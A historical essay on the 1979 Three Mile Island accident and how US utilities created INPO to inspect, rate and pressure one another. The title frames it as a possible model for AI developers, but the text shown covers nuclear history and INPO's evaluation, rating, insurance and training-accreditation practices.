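# INPO Peer Evaluation of Nuclear Operators After Three Mile Island, and Whether Frontier AI Developers Could Do the Same

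## The accident at Three Mile Island and the industry it struck

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body through which US nuclear plant operators inspect and grade one another. The utilities founded it in 1979, months after an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania wrecked a nearly new reactor. INPO keeps its findings confidential and has no legal power to close a plant. Even so, people who study hazardous industries often cite it as a rare case of companies seriously regulating one another, and some now ask whether the firms that train the most capable AI models could set up something similar. People disagree about how much INPO achieved and why the utilities submitted to it. Both disagreements stem from the accident and the unusual industry in which it happened.

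### How a reactor makes power

A nuclear plant boils water to turn a turbine, as a coal plant does. Its heat comes from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in a bundle of fuel rods called the core. About two-thirds of the American plants running in early 1979 were pressurised water reactors, which have two separate water circuits. In the primary loop, water passes through the core at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit, under so much pressure that it cannot boil. It then flows through steam generators, where it boils the water in the secondary loop, and the steam drives the turbine. The reactor that failed held about a hundred tons of uranium in 36,816 thin rods, inside a steel vessel with walls nine inches thick, according to *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history that the federal regulator sponsored but did not control. The vessel stands inside the containment, a sealed building meant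 to hold in whatever escapes.

Control rods can stop fission within seconds, in a rapid shutdown called a scram. The fuel keeps producing heat afterward because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay. This decay heat starts at about 6 percent of the reactor's full output and is still near 1 percent a couple of hours later, which in a large reactor is enough to boil away tens of tons of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel rods dry out, overheat and melt. Much of the safety equipment in a nuclear plant exists only to keep water on the core after a shutdown.

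### Many utilities and a young regulator

Roughly seventy power reactors were licensed to operate in the United States in 1979, and many separate electric utilities owned them. Most of these utilities were regional monopolies, each with its own territory and with rates set by a state commission, largely on the basis of its costs. A utility in Ohio therefore did not compete with one in Pennsylvania for customers, and the two might well sell each other spare electricity, but they ran their plants separately. In *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a speech from the autumn of 1979, Selby, the head of Consumers Power in Michigan, said that sixty companies had each named a coordinator for the response to the accident.

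Many of them had entered nuclear power by buying a finished plant. Utilities hesitated over the technology until 1963, when General Electric offered Jersey Central Power and Light a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, an arrangement known as a "turnkey" contract. Westinghouse copied the offer. Both manufacturers lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts, but they set off a rush of orders, and Combustion Engineering and Babcock and Wilcox also sold reactors. A utility could therefore own a reactor while relying heavily on the manufacturer's engineers. The manufacturer was also the obvious source of news about trouble at other plants of the same design.

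The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulated the industry, was four years old at the time of the accident. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which one critic compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. Congress split the agency in 1974, and the NRC opened in January 1975 with safety as its only task. Five commissioners head the NRC, which writes the safety rules. Its inspectors visit plants, and it can fine an owner, demand changes or order a reactor to shut down. When the accident happened, it licensed plants in two steps, first a permit to build and then a licence to load fuel and operate. It also examined individual operators, who had to renew their licences every two years.

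Those are strong powers, but the NRC used them mainly on equipment. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that regulators and the industry had assumed a dangerous loss of cooling water would most likely start with a large pipe breaking. They designed their defences around that event. They gave much less thought to small faults that control room operators might misread, and Walker writes that operator training was not a high priority for either the NRC or the industry.

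### The accident of 28 March 1979

At four in the morning, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a plant near Harrisburg operated by Metropolitan Edison, was running at 97 percent of full power. Workers had spent hours trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies the secondary loop's water. The pumps there shut down, for reasons nobody ever established. One second later the main feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators, also shut down, and the turbine stopped as designed. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left two valves closed on their lines, so no water got through.

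The primary loop now had no way to shed its heat, and its pressure climbed. After three seconds, a relief valve opened to let off some of the pressure. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tall tank of water and steam that keeps the pressure in the primary loop steady. After eight seconds, the reactor scrammed, stopping the chain reaction. Such events had happened before. Pressure then fell, and the valve should have closed about ten seconds after it opened. Instead it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to pour out through it.

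The crew did not realise the valve was open. A lamp on the control panel lit up when electric current went to the valve to open it, but it did not show the valve's actual position. The lamp was dark, so they thought the valve was closed. A gauge for the tank that caught the escaping water could have shown them the leak, but it was behind the seven-foot instrument panels, and more than a hundred alarm lights were flashing on the front. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

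The operators also misjudged how much water was in the reactor vessel. No instrument measured it because, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains, the vessel was always full in normal running and a gauge had seemed unnecessary. Operators inferred the level from the pressurizer instead. With a valve open at the top of the pressurizer, water surged up into it, and its gauge rose while the core was losing coolant. Metropolitan Edison and Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's maker, had both trained operators never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion they would be unable to control the pressure. About two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and sent in around a thousand gallons a minute, enough to make up for the leak. The crew thought this water was causing the level to rise. At four and a half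 minutes, the shift foreman ordered one pump shut off and the other cut back sharply.

A little over an hour into the accident, steam forming in the water made the four pumps that push water through the core shake so hard that people felt it in the control room. The crew followed their training again and turned the pumps off to save them from damage, two at 5:14 and two at 5:41, which ended the last effective cooling. Steam collected at the top of the vessel, and the water level sank, exposing the fuel. The fuel's metal casing reacted with the steam and gave off hydrogen. At 6:22 Brian Mehler, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift, worked out from the temperature and pressure readings that the relief valve must be at least partly open, and had a backup valve shut behind it. By then about 32,000 gallons had escaped, more than a third of the water in the primary loop. Years later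 researchers found that about half the core had melted.

Walker judges that any one of several simple actions, such as closing the valve or leaving the emergency pumps alone, would have saved the core during the first hundred minutes. According to Selby, the industry's own analysts counted about two dozen contributing factors and thought that a small difference in almost any one of them would have prevented the damage.

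The containment held, and very little radioactivity got out. Fewer than 20 of the roughly 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. It puts the highest possible dose at the edge of the site below 100 millirem, which is roughly what a resident receives from natural sources in a year. Studies over the next two decades found no rise in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

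The accident still frightened people. A bubble of hydrogen had collected in the reactor vessel, and the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, worried in the following days that it might explode. Officials contradicted one another about the danger. The governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave, and about 144,000 people left over five days. The NRC then worked out that the vessel held too little oxygen for the bubble to burn. In polls taken afterwards, more Americans opposed building new reactors than supported it, for the first time in one survey, although most did not want to close the existing ones.

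### The warning from Davis-Besse

The same thing had already happened once, on 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The plant, which also had a Babcock and Wilcox reactor, lost feedwater while running at 9 percent of full power. NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* reports that the relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Within six minutes the water in the primary loop had reached its boiling point for that pressure, and the pressurizer gauge went to its maximum. As at Three Mile Island, operators turned off the emergency pumps. After 22 minutes by Walker's account, or about 25 by the NRC record, one of them recognised that the valve was open and shut the backup valve. The plant was not damaged, partly because it had been running at such low power.

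Eighteen months was enough time to warn other operators, and several people tried. Toledo Edison, the plant's owner, investigated but did nothing about the confusing signals its operators had faced. Safety engineers at Babcock and Wilcox saw at once that the same response in a reactor at higher power could uncover the core. They drafted guidance telling every owner of a Babcock and Wilcox reactor to keep the emergency pumps running unless pressure had returned to normal or the low-pressure cooling system had taken over. Pressure at Three Mile Island was low when the shift foreman had the pumps cut back, so an operator following that guidance would have left them running. But the guidance stalled among the company's divisions and never reached any plant owner.

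The NRC did no better. Its inspectors investigated the event at length and concluded that it raised no safety problem for other plants. One regional inspector, James Creswell, disagreed. He saw the operators' confusion as part of a pattern of poor management at Toledo Edison and kept raising it until, in early March 1979, he met two of the commissioners and urged them to close Davis-Besse. On 29 March, the day after the accident at Three Mile Island, one of the two, John Ahearne, asked the staff for a report.

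Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that night in 1977, titled his later account of the two events *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, and the evidence largely supports him. The senior people on duty at Three Mile Island had trained in the nuclear navy, and the plant's operators as a group scored above the national average in the NRC's examinations. But the examinations mostly covered routine tasks and memorised material, with little practice in working out what an unfamiliar set of readings meant.

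### What the Kemeny Commission asked for

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported at the end of October 1979. It thought the plant's equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. Those failures extended well beyond the four men on the night shift, and the commission criticised their training, the written procedures, the design of the control room, the management of Metropolitan Edison and the organisation of the NRC. It blamed the whole system for losing the lesson of Davis-Besse. It also thought that years without a serious accident had persuaded nearly everyone that the plants were safe enough, so they concentrated on equipment and neglected the people running it.

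The Kemeny Commission advised the government to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners with a single administrator, which Carter did not do. It also made recommendations to the industry, arguing that following regulations does not by itself make a plant safe and that too many regulations can even distract from safety. The companies should set and police their own standards of excellence, for management as well as equipment, and have independent evaluators check them. They should collect and study operating experience from every plant and share it quickly. Each company should have a safety group that reports directly to senior management. The commission also asked the state bodies that set electricity rates to consider how their decisions affected safety spending.

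Utility executives needed little persuading, at least in public. Selby said when the report came out that nuclear power had been "on trial, probably for its life" since the spring. An industry committee had already recommended creating INPO. He also maintained that regulation mattered less to real safety than the utilities' own efforts. The Davis-Besse affair reflects poorly on the NRC, but it also counts against Selby's claim, since the owner and the manufacturer had the information first.

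### Cancelled orders and idle plants

The commercial damage was large, though the accident caused only part of it. *THE BIG PICTURE*, in the trade magazine POWER, reports that by 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45 percent of all the commercial capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. The magazine also lists causes that date from the early 1970s: weak demand forecasts, trouble raising money, and competition from coal. Later counts are higher. POWER (2018) reports more than 100 cancellations among some 230 projects, with construction under way on nearly half of the cancelled units, and Visualizing Energy's *Watch the history of nuclear power in the U.S* gives more than 120 cancelled orders.

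Individual projects show how hard it is to separate the accident's effect from other causes. The NRC's list of cancelled reactors includes two that Wisconsin Electric planned at Haven, one cancelled in 1978, before the accident, and the other in 1980. Long Island Lighting cancelled two large reactors at Jamesport in 1980 although it already held the construction permits. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* dates the last new construction start before 2013 to 1977 and attributes the gap mainly to cheap gas and construction delays. An industry association has reason to play down the accident, but the date supports its account, since the boom had already ended by then.

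The accident's effect on reactors already in service was much clearer. In the spring of 1979 the NRC had the owners of the seven other operating Babcock and Wilcox reactors shut them down while they changed equipment and procedures and retrained their operators. Apart from Toledo Edison, which owned Davis-Besse, these companies had played no part in the events at Three Mile Island. Most of the reactors were back in service within months. Metropolitan Edison's undamaged Unit 1, which had been shut down for refuelling when the accident happened, did not restart until October 1985, the same month that workers began removing the damaged fuel from Unit 2.

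## How the utilities founded INPO

In April 1979, within weeks of the accident, the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of the privately owned electric companies, formed a committee of eight senior utility executives to direct the industry's response. Floyd Lewis, the head of Middle South Utilities, chaired it. The committee had the utilities' joint research body, the Electric Power Research Institute, open a Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, which reconstructed the accident from instrument charts and computer records. The reconstruction did not settle whether companies chose, trained and checked their operators well enough. The Atomic Industrial Forum, another trade association, took up that problem and, according to Selby, recommended a permanent institute devoted to plant operation. Lewis's committee asked William Lee of Duke Power and Jack Pfister of Salt River Project, a publicly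 owned utility in Arizona, to lead the design of the institute.

### A plan that came before the Kemeny report

On 28 June, four trade associations representing private companies, public utilities and rural cooperatives announced plans for a national institute that would set "benchmarks for excellence". Many of the people who would have to pay for it had not yet agreed. Roger Mattson, who led the NRC's task force on the lessons of the accident, met the organisers in August. He noted in *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives on Establishment of an Institute* (1979) that they still had to convince 250 utility chief executives and planned to do so at regional meetings by early September. They had no site or director, but they expected the institute to have a staff of about 200, open by January 1980, and help evaluate plants and accredit training courses. They also expected to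 make membership a condition of joining a new mutual insurance scheme.

The dates suggest that the Kemeny Commission played a smaller role in INPO's founding than people imply when they call INPO the industry's answer to it. The commission's report, published at the end of October, called INPO "recently created" and suggested that INPO or a similar body might run the programme of standards and independent evaluations the commission wanted. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) does give the commission some credit for the decision. The commission had been at work since the spring, and utility executives could guess that it would demand something of them. By moving early, they got to design the institute themselves. They then recruited two of the commission's former members, Patrick Haggerty and Thomas Pigford, as advisers.

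The utilities incorporated INPO in 1979, and Public Utilities Fortnightly's *We Need an INPO for Wildfires* (2025) dates its start to December. *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, a 1980 editorial in the libertarian magazine Reason, says INPO opened in Atlanta in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million. The magazine hoped that INPO and the insurers would eventually replace the NRC. INPO's directors did not go that far. Lee told the NRC's commissioners that they might one day accept INPO's standards, as they accepted the engineering profession's code for boilers and pressure vessels, and audit utilities against them. John Ahearne, then the NRC's chairman, replied that the law required the agency to do its own job until it formally found that something else met the requirements.

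### Choosing an admiral

That exchange took place at a public briefing on 11 March 1980. The transcript, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), is the best record of what the founders thought they were building. Lee, by then INPO's chairman, said the founders had considered 107 candidates for president. They chose Eugene "Dennis" Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine. He had also helped set up the formal teams that inspected the Navy's reactors from about 1966.

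According to Nuclear News' *Ann Winters* (2018), an interview with Wilkinson's assistant at INPO, the search committee had concluded that nobody in the commercial industry was right for the job. Lee turned to retired Navy officers and telephoned Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, about each one. Each time, Rickover shouted that the man was no good and hung up. When Lee asked about Wilkinson, Rickover shouted that he was too good for Lee and hung up again. Lee loved telling this story and may have embellished it over the years. Wilkinson, who was comfortably settled in California and about to head an engineering company, turned the job down several times. Lee won him over only by presenting INPO as a service to the country.

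### What INPO took from the nuclear Navy

Rickover had explained his methods to a congressional subcommittee eight weeks after the accident. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979) he said that he was responsible for 153 reactors and that naval reactors had gone 26 years without an accident. He had set stricter standards than power plants had used before. Operators trained for a year before joining their first nuclear ship. Specially trained inspectors visited often and followed up on any problems they found, and Rickover read the results himself. Each captain also had to write to him periodically about problems with the ship's propulsion plant. He thought that when several people share responsibility, nobody has it, so he insisted that one identifiable person should answer for the whole programme.

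INPO adopted a standard well above the legal minimum. Lee admitted to the commissioners that the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation". Wilkinson said INPO's benchmarks would represent the best performance at any plant in the country and would rise as plants improved. He did not expect anyone to reach 100 percent, but he had learned in the Navy that people who aim for 90 percent fall short of it.

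INPO also adopted the principle that the person in command is personally responsible. On a ship that is the captain, and Wilkinson decided that at a utility it was the chief executive, so he took INPO's findings to the top of the company. He committed to visiting every nuclear plant in the country, 70 to 80 sites, and attended the closing meeting of every evaluation. Joe Colvin, who worked for him, recalled in Nuclear News that he went partly to make sure the chief executive was there and understood the problems INPO had found.

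Rickover might have doubted that this would be enough. He warned the subcommittee that his programme worked only as a whole. An admiral whose conventional ships kept breaking down had once asked him for a copy of one procedure, and it had not helped. INPO could copy only parts of the system. Rickover interviewed every officer candidate, controlled reactor design and could remove people who fell short, and Wilkinson could do none of this at a utility. Naval training alone had not prevented the accident, since the senior people on duty at Three Mile Island had it.

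By about 1990, 65 of INPO's roughly 400 employees had served in Rickover's programme, including nine of the top eleven executives, according to a letter by Wilkinson's successor, Zack Pate (2015). Pate believes that without Rickover's influence INPO would still have existed but might have confined itself to meetings and papers. He had worked for Rickover for three years, so his judgement is hardly neutral, but the staffing figures do show that many employees brought habits from Rickover's programme.

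### Members, money and staff

The utilities quickly agreed to pay. By the March 1980 briefing, 54 of the 64 eligible companies had sent their first year's dues and none had refused. Companies still building a reactor could also join. To set dues, INPO gave each company one point for membership, one for each plant site and half a point for each reactor, then divided its $11 million budget by the total number of points. Each point cost about $39,000, so a company with a single reactor owed roughly $100,000, less than 1 percent of the budget.

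INPO reported that by 2007 it had 27 members, a budget of $81.6 million and about 360 people. Every company with legal authority to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had belonged continuously since INPO was founded. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant is still a member, although several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join.

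Each year the members elect a board of directors from among their senior executives. In 2007 the board consisted of twelve chief executives and two presidents. At least two directors must have recent experience directly supervising a nuclear plant, and at least one must represent a publicly owned utility. The board approves the dues and elects INPO's president, who reports to it.

INPO's permanent staff work alongside employees on loan from the utilities, typically for 18 to 24 months. In March 1980, 11 of its 36 people were on loan. Wilkinson had asked the companies for the most experienced operators they could spare because he could not hire fast enough. He wanted permanent staff to make up most of each evaluation team but planned to keep one or two borrowed employees on each team even after he had filled the vacancies. Borrowed operators would see good and bad practice at many plants and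 take that knowledge back to their own company.

INPO does not promote nuclear power to the public or to legislators. It says doing so would damage its credibility and could end its tax status as a charity. This boundary was less clear at first. Lee ended the March 1980 briefing by complaining of a "regulatory morass" and asking the commissioners to rank their demands on the utilities. He said one plan under consideration would take an estimated 13,000 years of staff time. In 1987 the industry gave the job of dealing with the NRC to a separate body in Washington, and Colvin left INPO to run it. That body later became part of the Nuclear Energy Institute.

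### An institute owned by the companies it inspects

Utility executives set INPO's budget and chose its president, yet INPO was supposed to tell them what was wrong with their plants. Peter Bradford, an NRC commissioner, raised this problem at the briefing, warning that industry groups that regulate themselves sometimes end up protecting the "lowest common denominator". Lee had assured him that INPO's standards would always be higher than the government's, but Bradford doubted that this would be easy to establish. Emissions limits are numbers, so anyone can see which is stricter, but INPO would be judging things like lines of authority and control room practice, where two sets of rules might differ without either being clearly stricter.

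The founders took some steps to make INPO independent of the utilities. They hired a president from outside the industry. They let the utilities help write the standards but, as the former utility executive Mike Wallace put it, "INPO decides". INPO also writes its criteria without making allowances for any one company's commitments, such as labour agreements. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) lists independence among the main reasons for INPO's success.

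They also appointed an Advisory Council made up mainly of people from outside the nuclear industry. Early members included a biochemist from a Harlem hospital, a former head of safety at NASA and a board member of several Texas environmental groups. The council, which can only advise, first met in February 1980, and Lee said it had raised questions that had never occurred to him.

INPO's board later approved a procedure for gradually increasing pressure on a member that will not fix its problems. INPO's chief executive first takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which it had never done as of 2007.

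These arrangements protect INPO better against one angry member than against all of them. A single company pays too little and has too few votes to do much harm, but a majority of the board could still cut the budget or replace the president. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, cited its independence from any *single* nuclear company when he explained its success to a Hoover Institution working group. Its independence from the industry as a whole depends on executives believing that a weak INPO would hurt them more than a strict one.

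The founders wanted to back up that belief with insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities were then setting up, would pay for replacement electricity after a nuclear accident. It would pay $2 million a week for a year, starting six months after the accident, then $1 million a week for another year. The estimated premium was $1.7 million a year for each reactor, and members might have to pay more after an accident, so each had reason to care how well the others ran their plants. The original plan was to sell the cover only to INPO members, but lawyers warned that this might break antitrust law, and NEIL began without the rule. Lee told the commissioners that he did not much mind how severe the penalty for ignoring INPO was, since the commissioners' own reaction to such a utility would affect its ability to raise money. Later, NEIL's members authorised it to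 read their INPO reports, and by 2007 INPO could say that a suspended company would have trouble getting insurance.

### Weak evaluations and reluctant members

INPO's early evaluations were not very good. "In the beginning, those teams won't be very qualified," Wilkinson told the commissioners. INPO had two teams, made up mostly of borrowed staff. It had completed one pilot evaluation and was about to start the second, at the Farley plant in Alabama. The teams had no finished criteria and had to develop them from what they saw on these visits. Wilkinson had not decided whether to grade plants, and he expected utilities to disagree, since some probably thought themselves better than others. He also assumed that the findings would become public. Lee corrected him, saying that each utility would decide for itself, but added that every company he had asked intended to publish. INPO and its members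 later agreed to keep the reports confidential.

INPO was quicker to respond to accidents. When the Crystal River plant in Florida had one on 26 February 1980, its owner asked INPO and the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center that night to help investigate. INPO staff arrived the next day and within two weeks had drafted a report with recommendations for other plants. The two bodies also planned to read every report of an unusual event that a utility filed with the NRC, and to dismiss one only if both agreed. If there was something to learn from a report, each utility would have to say what it had done about it, and INPO's evaluators would check. Nobody had that job in 1977, and the warning from Davis-Besse never reached the other plants.

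Colvin recalled that some chief executives now expected INPO to fix all the industry's problems overnight. Others did not like being told what to do. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of how the industry changed, describes the poor state of safety before the accident and then INPO's rise. Rees concludes that self-regulation worked surprisingly well. He calls the system "communitarian regulation", meaning that the companies developed a shared idea of how a responsible operator behaves and pressured those that fell short.

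That pressure took time to develop. Wallace says that some unnamed members challenged INPO during its first five years, and that senior executives responded by reviewing the institute. The executives then gave it more authority and demanded more accountability.

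## What happens in an INPO plant evaluation

INPO has turned the improvised visits of 1980 into a fixed procedure. In 2007, a team of 15 to 20 people evaluated each US plant about every two years. INPO changed the schedule in 2021 and describes the current one in a chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Each plant now has a full review every four years under the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international body founded in 1989. Midway between full reviews, a smaller team makes what INPO calls a continuum site visit. INPO is the main source on its own methods, and its accounts are precise about procedure, but it has an interest in showing that the system works.

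### Criteria and data

Evaluators compare each plant with a document called the Performance Objectives and Criteria. Each objective describes in broad terms how an excellent plant does something, and the criteria under it list what an evaluator should expect to see. The document covers 15 areas. Some, such as maintenance, chemistry and training, correspond to a department, while others, such as equipment reliability and how well staff learn from mistakes, cut across departments. Every plant has a copy, so Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, likened the evaluation to an "open book quiz". Even so, INPO concedes that plants find the objectives difficult to meet consistently.

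Much of the work happens before the plant visit. Utilities send INPO monthly operating data, including unplanned scrams, the condition of safety systems, lost output, workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents. An INPO employee called a continuum leader follows about six plants and sends each plant's managers a performance summary twice a quarter. INPO also sorts plants into three categories. Plants in "Monitoring" get routine contact, those in "Augmented Monitoring" need a detailed improvement plan, and INPO thinks those in "Full Monitoring" generally cannot recover without outside help. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive vice president, said that just under 70 percent of the plants INPO follows, some of them abroad, were in "Monitoring" and that INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030.

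INPO uses the data to decide how many people to send on its smaller visits. A continuum site visit starts with four people: the continuum leader, a specialist in how organisations work, an INPO representative for the closing meeting, and one person from the industry. INPO adds specialists in areas where the data look bad, and can enlarge the team again after it arrives. Some evaluators go earlier to watch a refuelling shutdown or another period of heavy work.

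### The team at the plant

A full review takes 18 to 25 people, who usually spend about two weeks on site. In 2007 INPO described a typical team as its own staff plus senior reactor operators, specialists from other utilities, a few employees of the company under review and a senior industry executive as adviser. WANO reviews add members from other countries. INPO could not staff these reviews with only its permanent staff of about 305, and it expected to borrow some 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

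The evaluators spend much of that time watching people work, including during any start-up, shutdown or emergency drill that falls within the visit. Instructors also simulate emergencies by introducing failures in a control room simulator, and the evaluators watch how the operating crew interprets the readings and responds. The federal examinations that the Three Mile Island operators had passed barely tested this skill.

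The team leader concentrates on management, assessing whether senior people set high standards and hear bad news, and whether the plant's internal auditors find problems. INPO also evaluates utilities' head offices every six years because it believes that decisions there about money and staff affect what happens in the plant.

When evaluators find a large enough gap between the plant and the criteria, they write an "area for improvement", a formal statement of the gap and its causes. On smaller visits, INPO calls it an "area of concern". An NRC inspector looks mainly for broken rules, but an INPO evaluator can also write up a legal practice. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh was defending plans to cut the NRC's own inspections at the time, so he had a reason to praise INPO's process.

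### The closing meeting and the rating

The visit ends with a meeting where the team reports to the utility's chief executive in front of the plant's managers. The team covers strengths, areas for improvement and the state of the plant's safety culture, meaning how far staff and leaders put safety first. Team members may also mention things they cannot document but think could become problems. Then the chief executive learns the plant's rating.

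The rating grew out of a workshop for chief executives in 1983. INPO prepared a set of indicators for each plant, including an overall judgement based on the evaluations and the opinions of its senior staff. The board then approved giving this judgement privately after every evaluation. INPO eventually turned it into a number because utility managers wanted to know more precisely where they stood.

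INPO rates plants on a five-grade scale, with 1 as excellent. It defined the scale that way in 2007, and its chapter in the NRC report still gives a range of 1 to 5. Some accounts list only four grades, probably because a 5 is so rare. A 5 means that the margin of safety has shrunk substantially, and by 2007 no plant had received one for more than ten years. INPO says that plants rated 1 or 2 have strong leaders, reliable equipment and staff who criticise their own work. At plants rated 3 or 4, leaders may tolerate low standards, equipment problems may be widespread, and staff may lack basic knowledge in several areas.

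A rating compares a plant with the standards of its day, which INPO has kept raising. In 2007 INPO reported that the number of plants rated 1 or 2 had stayed roughly constant while the standards rose, so a plant had to improve to keep its rating. Ratings are therefore useful for pressing managers to improve, but they are a poor measure of change across decades.

The utility must respond in writing to each area for improvement and commit to specific corrections, which INPO includes in the final report. Later teams check whether the corrections worked. INPO also tracks how many areas for improvement resemble ones from the previous evaluation, which is a reasonable test of whether plants fix problems.

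### Why a number worries a chief executive

At first INPO sent its evaluation reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the poor performers. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) recounts that Rees read dozens of these reports and found the wording careful and tactful, because the chief executives INPO answered to were nervous about what blunt reports might do to them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Ellis credits the change with franker discussion, but it also meant that poor performers were no longer shamed before the industry, unless executives had some other way to learn who was doing badly.

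Chief executives learn how their companies' grades compare at INPO's annual conference, in a session only they attend. One of them described the session to Rees. Pate, then INPO's president, showed slides listing the utilities in order of their ratings. The companies rated 1 came first and received praise and a plaque. Those rated 3 sat quietly. By the time Pate reached the companies rated 4 and 5, the whole group was discussing their problems. The executive said he and his colleagues had no other way to find out how their peers ranked. He called it "management by embarrassment" and said it worked because of ego, since nobody who had risen to run a large utility wanted to look like a failure among equals.

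This is one man's recollection from the early 1990s or before, and outsiders cannot watch the session, but other evidence fits it. Wallace put participation at 100 percent. The conference still takes place, and not all of it is private. In November 2025 David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, appeared there in conversation with Place.

Embarrassment may not be enough for a company that cannot or will not improve. INPO has a procedure for gradually increasing the pressure on members that refuse to fix a problem, perform badly for a long time or have their training programmes put on probation. It can begin with a letter from INPO's president to the company's chief executive and a private meeting. INPO can also go to the company's directors and call its executives before INPO's own board. Taylor and Wolak report that INPO has pressed owners on several occasions to shut a plant, delay a start-up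 or change the management, most forcefully at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where the top managers lost their jobs.

INPO also offers help, and gives the weakest plants priority. A plant's managers can ask for an assistance visit, or INPO can suggest one, and the team usually includes somebody from a plant that handles the problem well. INPO made 289 of these visits in 2006 and took along 327 people from other utilities. About six months after a visit, INPO checks whether it helped. For a plant in deep or prolonged trouble, INPO can set up an oversight board of its own and industry executives, who review progress on a schedule. Operators may be more willing to accept criticism when the critics also send people to help. INPO says managers value the visits highly, but that claim rests on its own reviews.

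### The insurance link

INPO membership is close to a condition of insurance, because NEIL reads the evaluation reports and a company suspended from INPO would struggle to get cover. The rating also influences what operators pay for insurance, according to INPO, Wallace and Ellis, and Wallace adds that it affects the extent of the cover.

None of them gives an amount. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) presents evidence that nuclear premiums are related to key measures of plant safety, which supports the general claim but does not isolate the effect of INPO's rating. Figures are available for a different policy, the liability insurance that pays for harm to the public before the shared Price-Anderson pool does. At one time American Nuclear Insurers charged an average of about $800,000 a year for an operating reactor, and could cut this by up to 20 percent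 or raise it by up to 30 percent depending on the plant's safety record. The difference between the best and worst records was about $400,000 a year. That insurer used its own safety factors, and NEIL's adjustments may be larger.

The premium looks like the weakest of these pressures, since even several times that sum would be small beside the cost of running a plant badly. Place told Camacho that recovering from a very simple scram costs roughly $10 million. If the premium effect is anything like the liability insurer's, a utility loses far more from one extra scram than from a poor grade. Losing cover altogether would be much more serious than a higher premium, and the insurer's access to the reports gives a chief executive one more reason to take them to the board.

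### Accrediting the training

INPO's inspectors evaluate plants, but a separate body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, makes the final decision on accrediting their training programmes. The industry gave the board this power in 1985, when it set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which INPO runs. Five board members sit on each case, drawn from a pool of 16 to 24 people from utilities, universities and non-nuclear industrial training, along with NRC nominees. No more than two of the five may work for a utility.

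A plant needs accreditation for each group of workers, including reactor operators, shift managers, electricians, mechanics, chemistry technicians and engineers. The staff first assess their own programme, then a team from INPO and other utilities visits, and finally the plant's representatives appear before the board. The board can renew the accreditation, put it on probation or withdraw it. Plants must renew it every six years, up from four in 2007.

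In 2006 the board renewed accreditation for 148 of the 160 programmes it considered and put the other 12, at two plants, on probation for six months. Both plants won renewal after making what INPO calls considerable corrections and investment. A refusal matters more than a bad rating in one respect, because the NRC has required proper training since 1993 and accepts accreditation as a way of meeting that rule. Place told Gallier that accreditation is the only thing INPO does that ties directly to federal regulation.

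### Circulating the lessons of small failures

In 1980 INPO planned to study the event reports that utilities filed with the NRC. It now requires members to report events and equipment failures to it directly, with deadlines set by urgency. A plant's staff must file a first record within six working days for the most urgent cases and within about a month for others. Complete reports on routine events are due within 90 days. In 2007 the US industry was submitting more than 2,000 entries a year, or 30 to 40 from each plant.

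INPO's analysts sort these reports and write up those relevant to other plants, assigning each write-up one of four levels. Write-ups at Levels 1 and 2 contain recommendations that every member must act on, while those at Levels 3 and 4 only describe events and trends. Evaluators check on site whether the staff have acted on the recommendations, as INPO planned from the start.

INPO gives two examples of the benefit, without naming the plants. Staff at one plant found scoring on a cylinder in an emergency diesel generator, which supplies power when the grid fails, and their report let other plants inspect their generators before any broke down. At another plant, evaluators checking an old recommendation noticed a transformer problem that would probably have led to catastrophic failure.

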